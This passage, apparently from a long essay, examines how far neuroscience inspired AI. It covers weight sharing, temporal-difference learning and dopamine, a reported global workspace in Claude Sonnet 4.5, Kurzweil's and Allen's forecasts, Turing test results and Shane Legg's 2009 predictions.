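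With fewer numbers to learn, a network needs fewer examples. Weight sharing is therefore an inductive bias, supplied by the designer. LeCun and Bengio's *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series* cites David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who had popularised backpropagation, for the technique. It justifies weight sharing by pointing out that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in the rest. This argument is about images and doesn't depend on evidence from research on cats. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) likewise attributes the network's ability to generalise to constraints that come from the task.

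Gershman's main finding about convolutional networks is that weight sharing contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel recorded. Fukushima made all the cells in a plane exact copies of one another, but the cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper varied. Some simple cells had a long, narrow central region with wide flanks, others had a large centre with narrow flanks, and some were lopsided. The cells' receptive fields, the parts of the visual field to which they responded, ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a large spread given that our sharpest vision covers about one degree. Thirty-six of the cells responded to only one eye and nine to either. In 1974, Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze.

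The 1974 result is the stronger evidence. A convolutional network has many planes, so a researcher who sampled a few dozen of its units would also find detectors of different shapes. But if receptive fields grow steadily towards the edge of vision, no plane of identical detectors can describe the whole visual cortex. Gershman concludes that researchers had biological grounds to reject the assumption that made these networks practical.

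Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses follow such a rule, or by what mechanism they could. To support the idea, he mentioned experiments on the optic tectum, a part of the brain that receives signals from the retina. If a surgeon removes half the tectum of an adult fish or amphibian, the connections grow back, and the whole retina maps onto the remaining half in the right order but compressed. Four decades later, he told Asian Scientist (*The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, 2021) that this regrowth had inspired the "seed cell" whose connections the other cells share.

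So weight sharing may have had a biological source after all, which Gershman doesn't discuss. The source is distant, though, because the experiments showed that nerve fibres can find their places in an orderly map, which does not imply that neighbouring cells have identical connections. The hierarchy, in which detectors alternate with cells that tolerate shifts, is a better case for transfer. It can be traced from a finding about cats to a design that worked, and LeCun himself is an author of the paper that credits Hubel and Wiesel.

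It is less clear whether computer vision depended on the recordings from cats' visual cortex. Zador and colleagues suggest that poor alignment between neuroscience and AI might explain the decades between those recordings and practical convolutional networks. But the networks also needed backpropagation, fast computers and many labelled images. An engineer who wanted a machine to recognise a letter anywhere on a page might have arrived at shared detectors from the problem alone.

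### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, rewards can come long after the actions that led to them. A backgammon player who wins after fifty moves has to work out which of them helped. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a solution, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the end of the game.

The learner keeps an estimate *V(s)* for each situation *s*: the total reward it expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less. When it moves from *s* to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it changes the old estimate:

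*V(s)* ← *V(s)* + *α*[*r* + *γV(s′)* − *V(s)*]

The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. The number *α* sets how far the learner moves towards the new estimate. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the learner's new estimate and its previous one.

Suppose that *V(s)* = 0.5 and that the learner moves to a situation with *V(s′)* = 1, receiving no reward on the way. With *γ* = 0.9, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With *α* = 0.1, *V(s)* rises by a tenth of the error, to 0.54. The learner has raised its estimate without receiving a reward, because it reached a promising situation. A second visit raises the estimate to 0.576, and if *V(s′)* stays at 1, further visits bring it closer to 0.9. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the reward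 to the situations that lead to it.

According to Zador and colleagues, insights into animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning. The works they cite start with Edward Thorndike's studies in the 1890s of how animals come to repeat actions that bring satisfaction. Gershman agrees that Sutton and Barto knew this literature unusually well. They wrote several papers on classical conditioning, the kind of learning by which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food after a signal.

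To find out how much the animal data contributed, Gershman compared two of Sutton and Barto's publications on conditioning, one from 1981 and one from 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used TD learning. He argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of ideas, we might have expected Sutton and Barto to invent the algorithm by 1981. Instead they spent the intervening years clarifying the problem that any system that learns from reward has to solve. Sutton published the theory of TD learning in 1988, and the better model of animal conditioning followed from it.

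The comparison shows that the data were not enough, but they may still have contributed, because people can take years to see what a puzzling result implies. Psychologists had also spent decades studying how animals learn to predict reward. Research on animals helped to pose the problem at Marr's top level, and Sutton and Barto then found an algorithm for it by thinking about machines as well as animals. Gershman calls this inspiration "in a fairly weak sense".

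### Dopamine neurons

The best-known link between TD learning and the brain came in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the prediction error with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons. These cells release a chemical involved in motivation and learning. They fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly received a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

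The formula gives the same pattern. The table sets *γ* to 1 for simplicity and gives the juice a value of 1.

| Event | *V(s)* before | Reward *r* | *V(s′)* after | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| The learned signal appears | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice arrives after the signal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |
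| Juice fails to arrive after the signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Drop |

Sejnowski had this likeness in mind when he compared dopamine neurons with a backgammon program. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, Arbib (2025) still calls dopamine the classic example of reinforcement learning in the brain. But Sutton had published the algorithm nine years before the comparison, so the recordings cannot have inspired it. Zador and colleagues nevertheless cite the 1997 paper among the works behind their claim that neural activity inspired reinforcement learning. Here an idea about machines helped neuroscientists make sense of their data.

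### Why data do not reveal principles by themselves

Gershman has a general explanation for this pattern. Most AI researchers who look to biology say they want computational principles, not anatomical details. But nobody can see a principle just by looking at recordings of neurons, and a program that finds patterns in the recordings only postpones the problem, because someone must still interpret its output. Researchers need a theory to know what kind of structure to look for.

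He observes that neuroscientists have often based their theories on mathematics developed in other fields. Claude Shannon's information theory, which grew out of communications engineering, led to models of how neurons encode signals efficiently. Neuroscientists also drew on the physics of large numbers of particles to model memory, and on statistics to model how people decide what they are seeing.

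Gershman agrees that inspiration is always loose, since nobody could copy a brain in full or would want to, but he thinks this threatens to make the term meaningless. If any vague likeness counts as inspiration, the claim that neuroscience inspired AI cannot be refuted and is of little use to an engineer. Someone who copies the visual cortex has to decide whether to keep each cell's preference for one eye, its sensitivity to motion and its firing rate when there is no stimulus. Fukushima dropped all three. Gershman thinks nobody can make such choices without already having a computational framework.

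Zador and colleagues accept part of this. They say the greatest challenge is working out which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter for AI, and they propose training researchers in both fields to do it. If Gershman is right, those researchers would need better theories more than better recordings. But his examples concern where neuroscientists found their mathematics, and engineers have a different problem, since they must choose among many designs that all look reasonable. Evidence about the brain can help them choose even if it suggests no new mathematics, as Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy arguably helped Fukushima.

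### The case for NeuroAI

In addition to their historical argument, Zador and colleagues argue that animals have abilities that machines lack, and that evolution has already solved much of the problem of producing them. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers could begin with worms and flies and work up to rodents and primates, using simulated bodies and neuroscientists' existing recordings from these species.

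The forecast behind this programme comes from Hans Moravec, who in 1988 described abstract thought as a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that depends on much older knowledge of how to perceive and move. Zador and colleagues infer that matching the perception and movement of animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

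This assumes that whatever took evolution longest will also take engineers longest. The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that. Zador and colleagues themselves note that programs could beat anyone at chess before a robot could fetch the chess set from the shelf, and language models have improved without first acquiring a squirrel's agility. Engineers can evidently skip steps that evolution had to take, at least for some abilities. Zador and colleagues answered in 2022 that such systems are brittle and fail in unfamiliar situations because they lack this foundation.

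Their argument about flight is stronger. Engineers can ignore birds, they say, because airliners don't need to fly like them. But anyone designing a machine to fly through a forest and land on a branch should study birds closely. The same applies to robots that must move as well as animals do, though this is a narrower claim than that all of AI needs neuroscience.

They also cite energy use. By their figures, training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. That much energy could run a brain for some 5,700 years. But this compares the energy used to create a model with the energy used to run a brain, and Arbib points out that an AI service has millions of users. He suggests that the question may be how to reduce the energy used per person to an acceptable level.

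Barto, Sejnowski and Zador all commented on a draft of Gershman's paper. Two years after it came out, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, restated the historical claim more boldly, saying that the major leaps in AI all originate in neuroscience. Gershman's objections apply more strongly to this version because it leaves no room for ideas that came from engineering. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, including Sejnowski, were more cautious in a January 2026 paper with the same main title. They wrote that neuroscience and AI have been only loosely connected in the past few years.

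These statements are compatible if neuroscience gave AI its start and has given it little since. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that AI often draws on decades-old findings about the brain. In that case, the record suggests that discoveries about the brain can take a long time to become useful to AI, and it offers little support for a forecast that the latest brain data will be useful soon. The workshop paper gives no specific date. It proposes research to have new architectures ready whether today's methods reach their limits "in three years or in fifteen".

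### Agreement as a clue

Gershman proposes a weaker use for neuroscience. If engineers devise an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, he takes this as a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least if the goal is human-like intelligence. TD learning and dopamine are a good example. He thinks such clues are most useful when the usual tests of AI systems do not clearly distinguish between algorithms.

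His own example is randomness. Neurons fire irregularly, and researchers have drawn on engineering to suggest that the noise helps a brain explore new options or sample from several possible interpretations. Engineers have also built chips that compute with random pulses and use far less energy than ordinary ones. When Harvard founded an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman told its directors that if they were serious about biological inspiration, they should limit its computers to the wattage of a light bulb, but they did not take his advice.

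He does not claim that agreement is necessary for a good algorithm or that it guarantees one. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often researchers also find matches for algorithms that turn out not to matter. As an invented example, suppose that 25 of 100 proposed algorithms will matter for AI, and that neuroscientists find supporting evidence for 60% of those 25 and 30% of the other 75. That gives 15 matches among the useful algorithms and 22 or 23 among the rest, so a match raises the chance that an algorithm matters from 25% to 40%. The rate of misleading matches could be high, because neuroscientists often search the brain with engineers' ideas already in mind.

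Researchers can now fit artificial neural networks to large sets of brain recordings, and Arbib fears that success at this will distract them from finding out how the brain works. A network that predicts the firing of neurons may be as hard to understand as the neurons themselves.

### A global workspace in a language model

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a match they found by working in the other direction, from a theory of the mind to an existing machine. The theory was global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel, outside awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of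 a person who, while reading, doesn't notice their brain adjusting their posture but can describe an image that comes to mind.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked whether some of its internal representations have five properties that people associate with conscious access: the model can report them, call them up on instruction, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and they make up only a small part of everything it represents.

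They began with reportability. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers, *h*. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in *h* at layer *ℓ* would affect the final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>

The final layer determines which word the model produces, so *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> converts the state at an earlier layer into a ranked list of words that this state tends to make the model produce sooner or later. Averaging filters out what the model happens to produce in one text, leaving what it could produce in general. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations found this way the J-space.

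The researchers selected these representations for reportability alone and found that they also had the other four properties. Anthropic also published responses from outside experts (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), which describe several of the experiments. In one, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the J-space contained first 9 and then 7. In another, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The model apparently relied on the J-space to answer questions about the passage but not to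 write the next word.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped turn Baars's idea into a neural theory, call the finding a landmark. They stress that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it, and suggest that it may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing. They are expert judges, but they also have a stake in the theory. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness consider the work highly significant but remain uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on another model.

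The J-space only partly matches the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the brain's architecture in a language model, because the model has no obviously separate specialised processors and passes information through its layers in one direction, while the brain's workspace depends on loops. The J-space holds about 25 active concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of the concepts overlap and a later analysis reduced them to about six distinct ideas. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues found some signs of this in the model, but Dehaene and Naccache think it still needs to be fully demonstrated.

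If the finding holds up, it is some evidence that brains and machines share a principle of intelligence. But Claude and the brain are not independent cases. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, so the similarities between their wings are evidence about flight. Claude learned from text written by people, who write down the thoughts they can report. A workspace in the model could therefore reflect the minds behind its training data rather than a solution that every flexible system must find. A similar result in a system that learned without human language would be much stronger evidence.

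Anthropic didn't need the theory to build a capable model, since the J-space was there before anyone looked for it. But the theory has already suggested a way to improve one. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations from the J-space.

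## Kurzweil, Allen and the forecast of a reverse-engineered brain by 2029

Gershman doubts that better recordings of the brain will be enough to reveal its principles. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for reading machines for blind people and for speech recognition, thought they would be nearly enough. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) forecast "a detailed understanding of how all the regions of the human brain work" within two decades. He expected engineers to turn this understanding into software, and computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

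| What Kurzweil expected in 2005 | By when |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence | About 2010 |
| The same power in a machine the size of a personal computer | About 2020 |
| A detailed understanding of every region of the brain | About 2025 |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s |
| Computers that pass the Turing test | End of the 2020s |

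In this schedule the hardware is ready years before the test, so the date of the test depends on the software. Kurzweil thought computing power was necessary but not sufficient, and he called tapping the brain's design the "most compelling scenario" for getting the software. In July 2006 he defended the forecast at AI@50 and gave a talk with almost the same title at a symposium for AAAI fellows. Chao and Aggarwal (2006) noted in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* that he listed both ordinary AI research and brain research as sources of ideas that were converging.

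Kurzweil recalled in a Wired interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, that the consensus at AI@50 was 50 years, while he was saying 23. Most of the voters there chose "more than 50 years" or "never", so the gap was wider than he remembered.

Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* proposed a principle of intelligence. He described the cortex as a hierarchy of some 300 million copies of one small circuit that recognises patterns.

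### Better scanners

Kurzweil compared brain research to an engineer trying to copy a competitor's computer. Magnetic sensors around the case would show which circuit board is busy during a task but not what it does. Probes on individual wires would let the engineer follow the signals and write down how the circuits work. He thought neuroscience was still at the stage of sensors around the case, but that its tools were improving exponentially. By his figures, the volumetric resolution of noninvasive brain scanners doubled about every year. He predicted that in the 2020s, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its neurons from close by. He wrote that colleagues who told him understanding the brain would take a century or more were extrapolating in a straight line.

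In 2005, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen in the blood, could distinguish points one to three millimetres apart. If its resolution by volume had doubled every year until 2025, it would have become about a million times finer, or a hundred times finer in each dimension. It could then have distinguished points 10 to 30 thousandths of a millimetre apart, roughly the size of a nerve cell's body. Human fMRI still resolves a few tenths of a millimetre at best, and nobody has sent robots through a brain's capillaries. Researchers get far sharper images from thin slices of dead tissue, but these do not show a brain at work.

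The forecast also depended on turning brain images into an understanding of how the brain works. Kurzweil believed that working models soon followed the data, and he said researchers already had impressive ones for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. One was a simulation of the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, built at the University of Texas with more than 10,000 model neurons and 300,000 connections. The researchers repeatedly paired a tone with a puff of air to the eyelid until the simulation responded to the tone alone, as people and animals learn to do. After they tuned its parameters somewhat, its results matched those from animals and people reasonably well. When they deleted parts of the simulation, its errors resembled those of rabbits with a damaged cerebellum.

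This is a real achievement, but the cerebellum is a favourable case because it has only a few types of cell, in a wiring pattern that repeats billions of times. Kurzweil himself called the cortex, which handles most of what we call thinking, the least understood part of the brain. For vision, he reported preliminary models of two areas and said that 36 others would have to wait for better scans.

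Kurzweil had trends for the growth of data, but he never measured how that growth translated into understanding, so his figure of two decades for understanding the brain was a judgement. He wrote that databases and model building were doubling about once a year. If the number of regions understood had also doubled annually, two dozen would have become 384 in four years and the job would have been nearly done by 2009, which he evidently didn't expect.

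### The size of the genome

Kurzweil's other main argument was that the brain cannot be too complicated to understand, because its initial design has to fit into the human genome. The genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. There are four letters, so each pair carries two bits, which gives six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this to 800 million. Much of the sequence is repetitive, so he estimated that compression would reduce it to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word. Slightly more than half of that describes the brain.

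He estimated that an adult brain contains about 10<sup>18</sup> bits of information, roughly a billion times as much as the compressed genome. The genome is therefore too small to list each of the brain's connections, so it must supply rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, while chance and experience determine the rest.

Kurzweil's estimate of the genome's compressed size has varied. Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, an earlier version of his argument, gave 23 million bytes. By 2010 he was using about 50 million, half of it for the brain, and he converted those 25 million bytes into a million lines of computer code. Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain. The biologist PZ Myers disagreed and attacked what he called "awfully bad logic" in Gizmodo's *ray kurzweil does not understand the brain*.

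Developmental biologists object to treating the genome as a plan of the finished brain. Genes specify proteins and help determine when and where cells make them. The proteins then have to fold, and the cells have to divide, move and respond to their neighbours, before there is a brain. Working out the brain from the genome sequence would require understanding or simulating all these steps. Marr used the first, protein folding, as an example of a problem that might have no compact theory.

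Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. Researchers would study the brain itself, and the genome only limited how much design there was to find. As a limit, the argument is sound. Let *L* be the length of the shortest complete description of something. Then, roughly,

*L*(newborn brain's design) ≤ *L*(genome) + *L*(the cell's machinery) + *L*(the surroundings and the laws of physics).

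Kurzweil considered the cell's machinery and judged that including it did not change the order of magnitude of the information in the brain's design. The laws of physics also take little information to state. So Myers's objection doesn't show that the design contains far more information than Kurzweil thought, although it does show how much work it would take to get from the description to the brain.

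However, a short description can be very hard to find or understand. A few lines of code and a 16-byte key can generate a billion digits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from the digits. The limit also applies only to the brain before it learns, and by Kurzweil's own figures, nearly all the information in an adult brain is added later.

Artificial neural networks offer a closer comparison, because a short training program can produce a model that its developers cannot explain. If the genome is something like a training program, its modest size suggests that people might build a powerful learner without an enormous design, but it gives much less reason to think they would understand how that learner works. Kurzweil's calculation therefore supports the feasibility of AI more than it supports the feasibility of reverse-engineering the brain.

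### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote the best-known reply to Kurzweil for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a consultant and former IBM executive, considered it the most thoughtful counter-argument he had seen. It disputed the later date in Kurzweil's book, 2045, when he expected a "singularity" in which machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence combined.

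In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's timeline would "absolutely require a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of the three would succeed by 2045, and argued that researchers had barely begun to understand the brain.

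They expected the reverse, because of what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". The closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find among neurons, and each discovery adds to what they need to explain. Suppose researchers have explained 10 of the 100 mechanisms they know about, and ten years later they have explained 40 but know of 800. They can explain four times as many mechanisms as before, but the share they can explain has fallen from 10% to 5%.

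A simple model shows why the brake matters so much to Kurzweil's forecast. Suppose that the amount of brain data doubles every year, so that after *t* years researchers have 2<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as they started with, and that each new step in understanding takes twice as much data as the one before, so that reaching step *n* requires 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Then *n* = *t*, and researchers advance by only one step a year even though their data grows exponentially. Under these assumptions, Kurzweil's colleagues could have accepted all his graphs and still been right to extrapolate understanding in a straight line.

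Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the book, since he cited only an essay from 2001 and did not address the book's arguments. The complaint was fair, because the book contains an answer to the brake. Kurzweil had written that models often become simpler at a higher level. The equations for one real transistor are complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. By the same reasoning, a researcher who worked at the right level could ignore most of the variation among neurons.

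Kurzweil's figures for the genome support part of his argument. Fewer than a billion bits of design have to account for about 100 trillion connections, or less than one bit per 100,000 connections. Most of the variation that Allen and Greaves had in mind must therefore come from repetition, chance or learning. But we know the simple description of a multiplying circuit because an engineer designed it to multiply. Neuroscientists have to discover what a brain circuit is for before they know which details they can leave out, which they can't do just by building better scanners.

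Other readers disagreed with an assumption that Kurzweil and Allen largely shared. Lincoln Cannon, a software engineer and writer on technology and religion, replied in October 2011 that the singularity "does not require understanding" (Cannon, 2011, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*). He was thinking of scanning, which lets people simulate a system they cannot explain. In a forum discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter thought Allen was too concerned with copying human intelligence. Allen had used the example of a program that cannot infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. The commenter suspected that by the time AI could make such inferences, human-level AI would not be far off.

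### How much of the brain researchers have explained

Two decades after Kurzweil's book, nobody understands in detail how all the regions of the brain work. In 2025, some of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's respondents still counted single neurons and small circuits among the unsolved problems, so the central scientific claim in Kurzweil's schedule has failed.

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He estimated that a functional simulation of the brain needs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011, about a year later than he had predicted. But nobody had a simulation of human intelligence to run on it.

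So far, Allen and Greaves have been right about neuroscience, but this doesn't prove that the complexity brake is the reason. Progress may have been slow because the tools, such as fMRI, improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected, or because researchers lacked a theory of what to look for. The complexity brake hypothesis predicts more specifically that understanding will remain slow even where the data are excellent.

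### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast about AI has an unusually clear test because he has bet on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kapor loses. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor explains that the judges communicate with a computer and a person by text alone and may raise any subject within human experience. The detailed rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

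Kurzweil expected brain research to help him win the bet. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, he called recognising and responding to emotion the most complex thing people do, and said that it would be the main target of reverse engineering. He argued in his 2005 book that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine with no real understanding of language, so a machine that passed the test would have to be about as complex as a person.

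Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the closest experiment so far to this test. Participants chatted for five minutes with another participant and one of four systems at the same time, then decided which partner was the human. The researchers tested two independent groups, assigned the conditions at random and registered their plans in advance. They told two of the language models to adopt a humanlike persona.

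| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. LLaMa's score did not differ significantly from 50%. Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real person, which suggests that they were wrong about how people write in such a chat. ELIZA and GPT-4o scored significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen call these results the first empirical evidence that an artificial system can pass a standard three-party Turing test.

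ELIZA's score shows how lenient a five-minute test can be. ELIZA finds keywords in what people type and replies with stock phrases, yet judges picked it over a real human nearly a quarter of the time. Few people would say that ELIZA has the understanding Kurzweil expected a questioner to detect. A two-hour test by a judge determined to catch the machine would be much harder, because the judge could return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and see whether it remembers. The study therefore doesn't settle the bet, but it makes Kapor's side look much less safe than it did in 2002.

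Kurzweil has not changed his date. In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the Metaculus forecast for the Turing test had been 2042 a year earlier, when he "was still saying 2029", and that it had since moved closer to his. He described the forecasters as AI experts, but anyone can enter a prediction on the Metaculus website. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, also keeps 2029.

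### A good date with the wrong route

Developers built the systems that did well in 2025 by training them on huge quantities of text with backpropagation, not by reverse-engineering the brain. In his book, Kurzweil said he thought the brain does not learn this way, because mammals appear to lack the backward connections that the method would need. He mentioned backpropagation as a useful tool for computer pattern recognition, and looked to brain research for much of what was still missing.

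How much credit Kurzweil deserves for his date depends on how he reached it. He expected sufficient hardware by 2010 or 2020, but predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test only in the late 2020s, to allow time for scanning and modelling the brain. That part of the plan failed, but engineers found another source of software in time to keep the date plausible. If he wins the bet in 2029, that will be weak evidence for his method of forecasting brain science.

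Kurzweil was more than lucky, though. He insisted that computing power would keep growing exponentially, and scaling depended on that growth. He also left room for ordinary AI research to contribute. Potter, who thought Kurzweil's dates were far too early, and most of the voters at AI@50 underestimated the chance that familiar methods would become much more capable with more computing power. But Moravec's forecast from a similar graph failed, which is a reason to be cautious about such extrapolations.

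Allen and Greaves made the opposite mistake. Their claim about neuroscience has held up, but it supports a late date for AI only if the other two routes to the software are also slow. Engineers have made the most progress on the third route they listed, creating something equivalent from scratch. The brittle programs of 2011 gave them reason to doubt that route, and their tightrope walker example was fair at the time, but language models now make the inference it calls for easily.

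They could still be right about AI. Their deadline of 2045 is far off, and a program that can pass for a person in a short chat may lack much of what they meant by human-level intelligence. But another fifteen years of slow progress in neuroscience would not show that they were right, because AI has already gained abilities they expected to come slowly, without the explanation of the brain that they thought would take so long.

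## Shane Legg's 2009 forecast and DeepMind's use of neuroscience

Shane Legg expected engineers to borrow some parts of the brain's design and invent the rest, whereas Kurzweil expected them to copy its software region by region. In 2009 Legg was a machine learning researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every December, and in that year's review, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he made five claims specific enough to grade. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind with the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman.

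| Legg's claim in December 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The fastest supercomputers reach about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020 | About a year and a half late |
| Researchers understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years (the view of experts he asked) | Still in dispute in 2026 |
| Neuroscientists who study the cortex are of little use to AGI for at least five years | Largely right |
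| Machine learning produces generative models able to fill the cortex's role in an AGI within ten years | Right about the kind of model, wrong about the methods; whether they fill the role is open |
| AGI of roughly human level most likely in 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036 | 2025 passed without agreement that AGI had arrived; the range is still open |

### Computing power

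Legg's graph used LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a large system of linear equations. He extended the trend to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or one exaflops. In November 2020 the fastest machine in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, Japan's Fugaku, reached 44% of that speed, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2020). TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) lists the American machine Frontier at 1.102 exaflops. Science News mentions tentative reports that Chinese machines missing from the ranking had already reached one exaflops.

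Fugaku passed one exaflops in 2020 on a test that allows less precise arithmetic, which is often good enough for machine learning. But Legg had chosen LINPACK, and by that measure growth was slowing. TOP500 (2020) counted the fewest new entries since the list began in 1993. Legg also forecast 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second before 2030, which would require the record to double about every fourteen months after Frontier.

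Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. In terms of Yudkowsky's formula, he thought *C* would soon be large enough and the date depended on *K*. He added that more computing power helps people search for algorithms and lets them use less efficient ones. He had also read that graphics cards sped up the training of some neural networks about a hundredfold. These remarks have held up better than his conclusion, because scaling relied on such chips.

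### Dopamine research after 2009

Legg asked leading experts whether we would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years. They said yes, and that they already had a pretty good idea how it works. Legg's supervisor was Peter Dayan, one of the three researchers who had matched dopamine to the prediction error of temporal-difference (TD) learning, so some of these experts may have been judging their own theory.

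Legg expected researchers to find out within a year or so which version of TD learning the brain uses, and he named Q-learning, Sarsa and actor-critic as candidates. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the learner will act as well as it can afterwards, while Sarsa uses the action the learner actually takes next. Actor-critic methods have one part that estimates the value of situations and another that chooses actions.

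DeepMind later added to the theory. Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward to expect in each situation. AI researchers had found that some programs performed at least twice as well if they kept many predictions, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested whether dopamine neurons do the same.

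A programmer can get a range of predictions just by varying how much weight each predictor gives to good surprises relative to bad ones. Suppose a signal leads to 10 drops of juice half the time and none otherwise. A predictor that weighs both surprises equally settles at 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight settles at 7.5, where the upward pull of 3 × 2.5 equals the downward pull of 1 × 7.5. One that gives bad surprises three times the weight settles at 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the error is −2.5 for the optimistic predictor and +2.5 for the pessimistic one.

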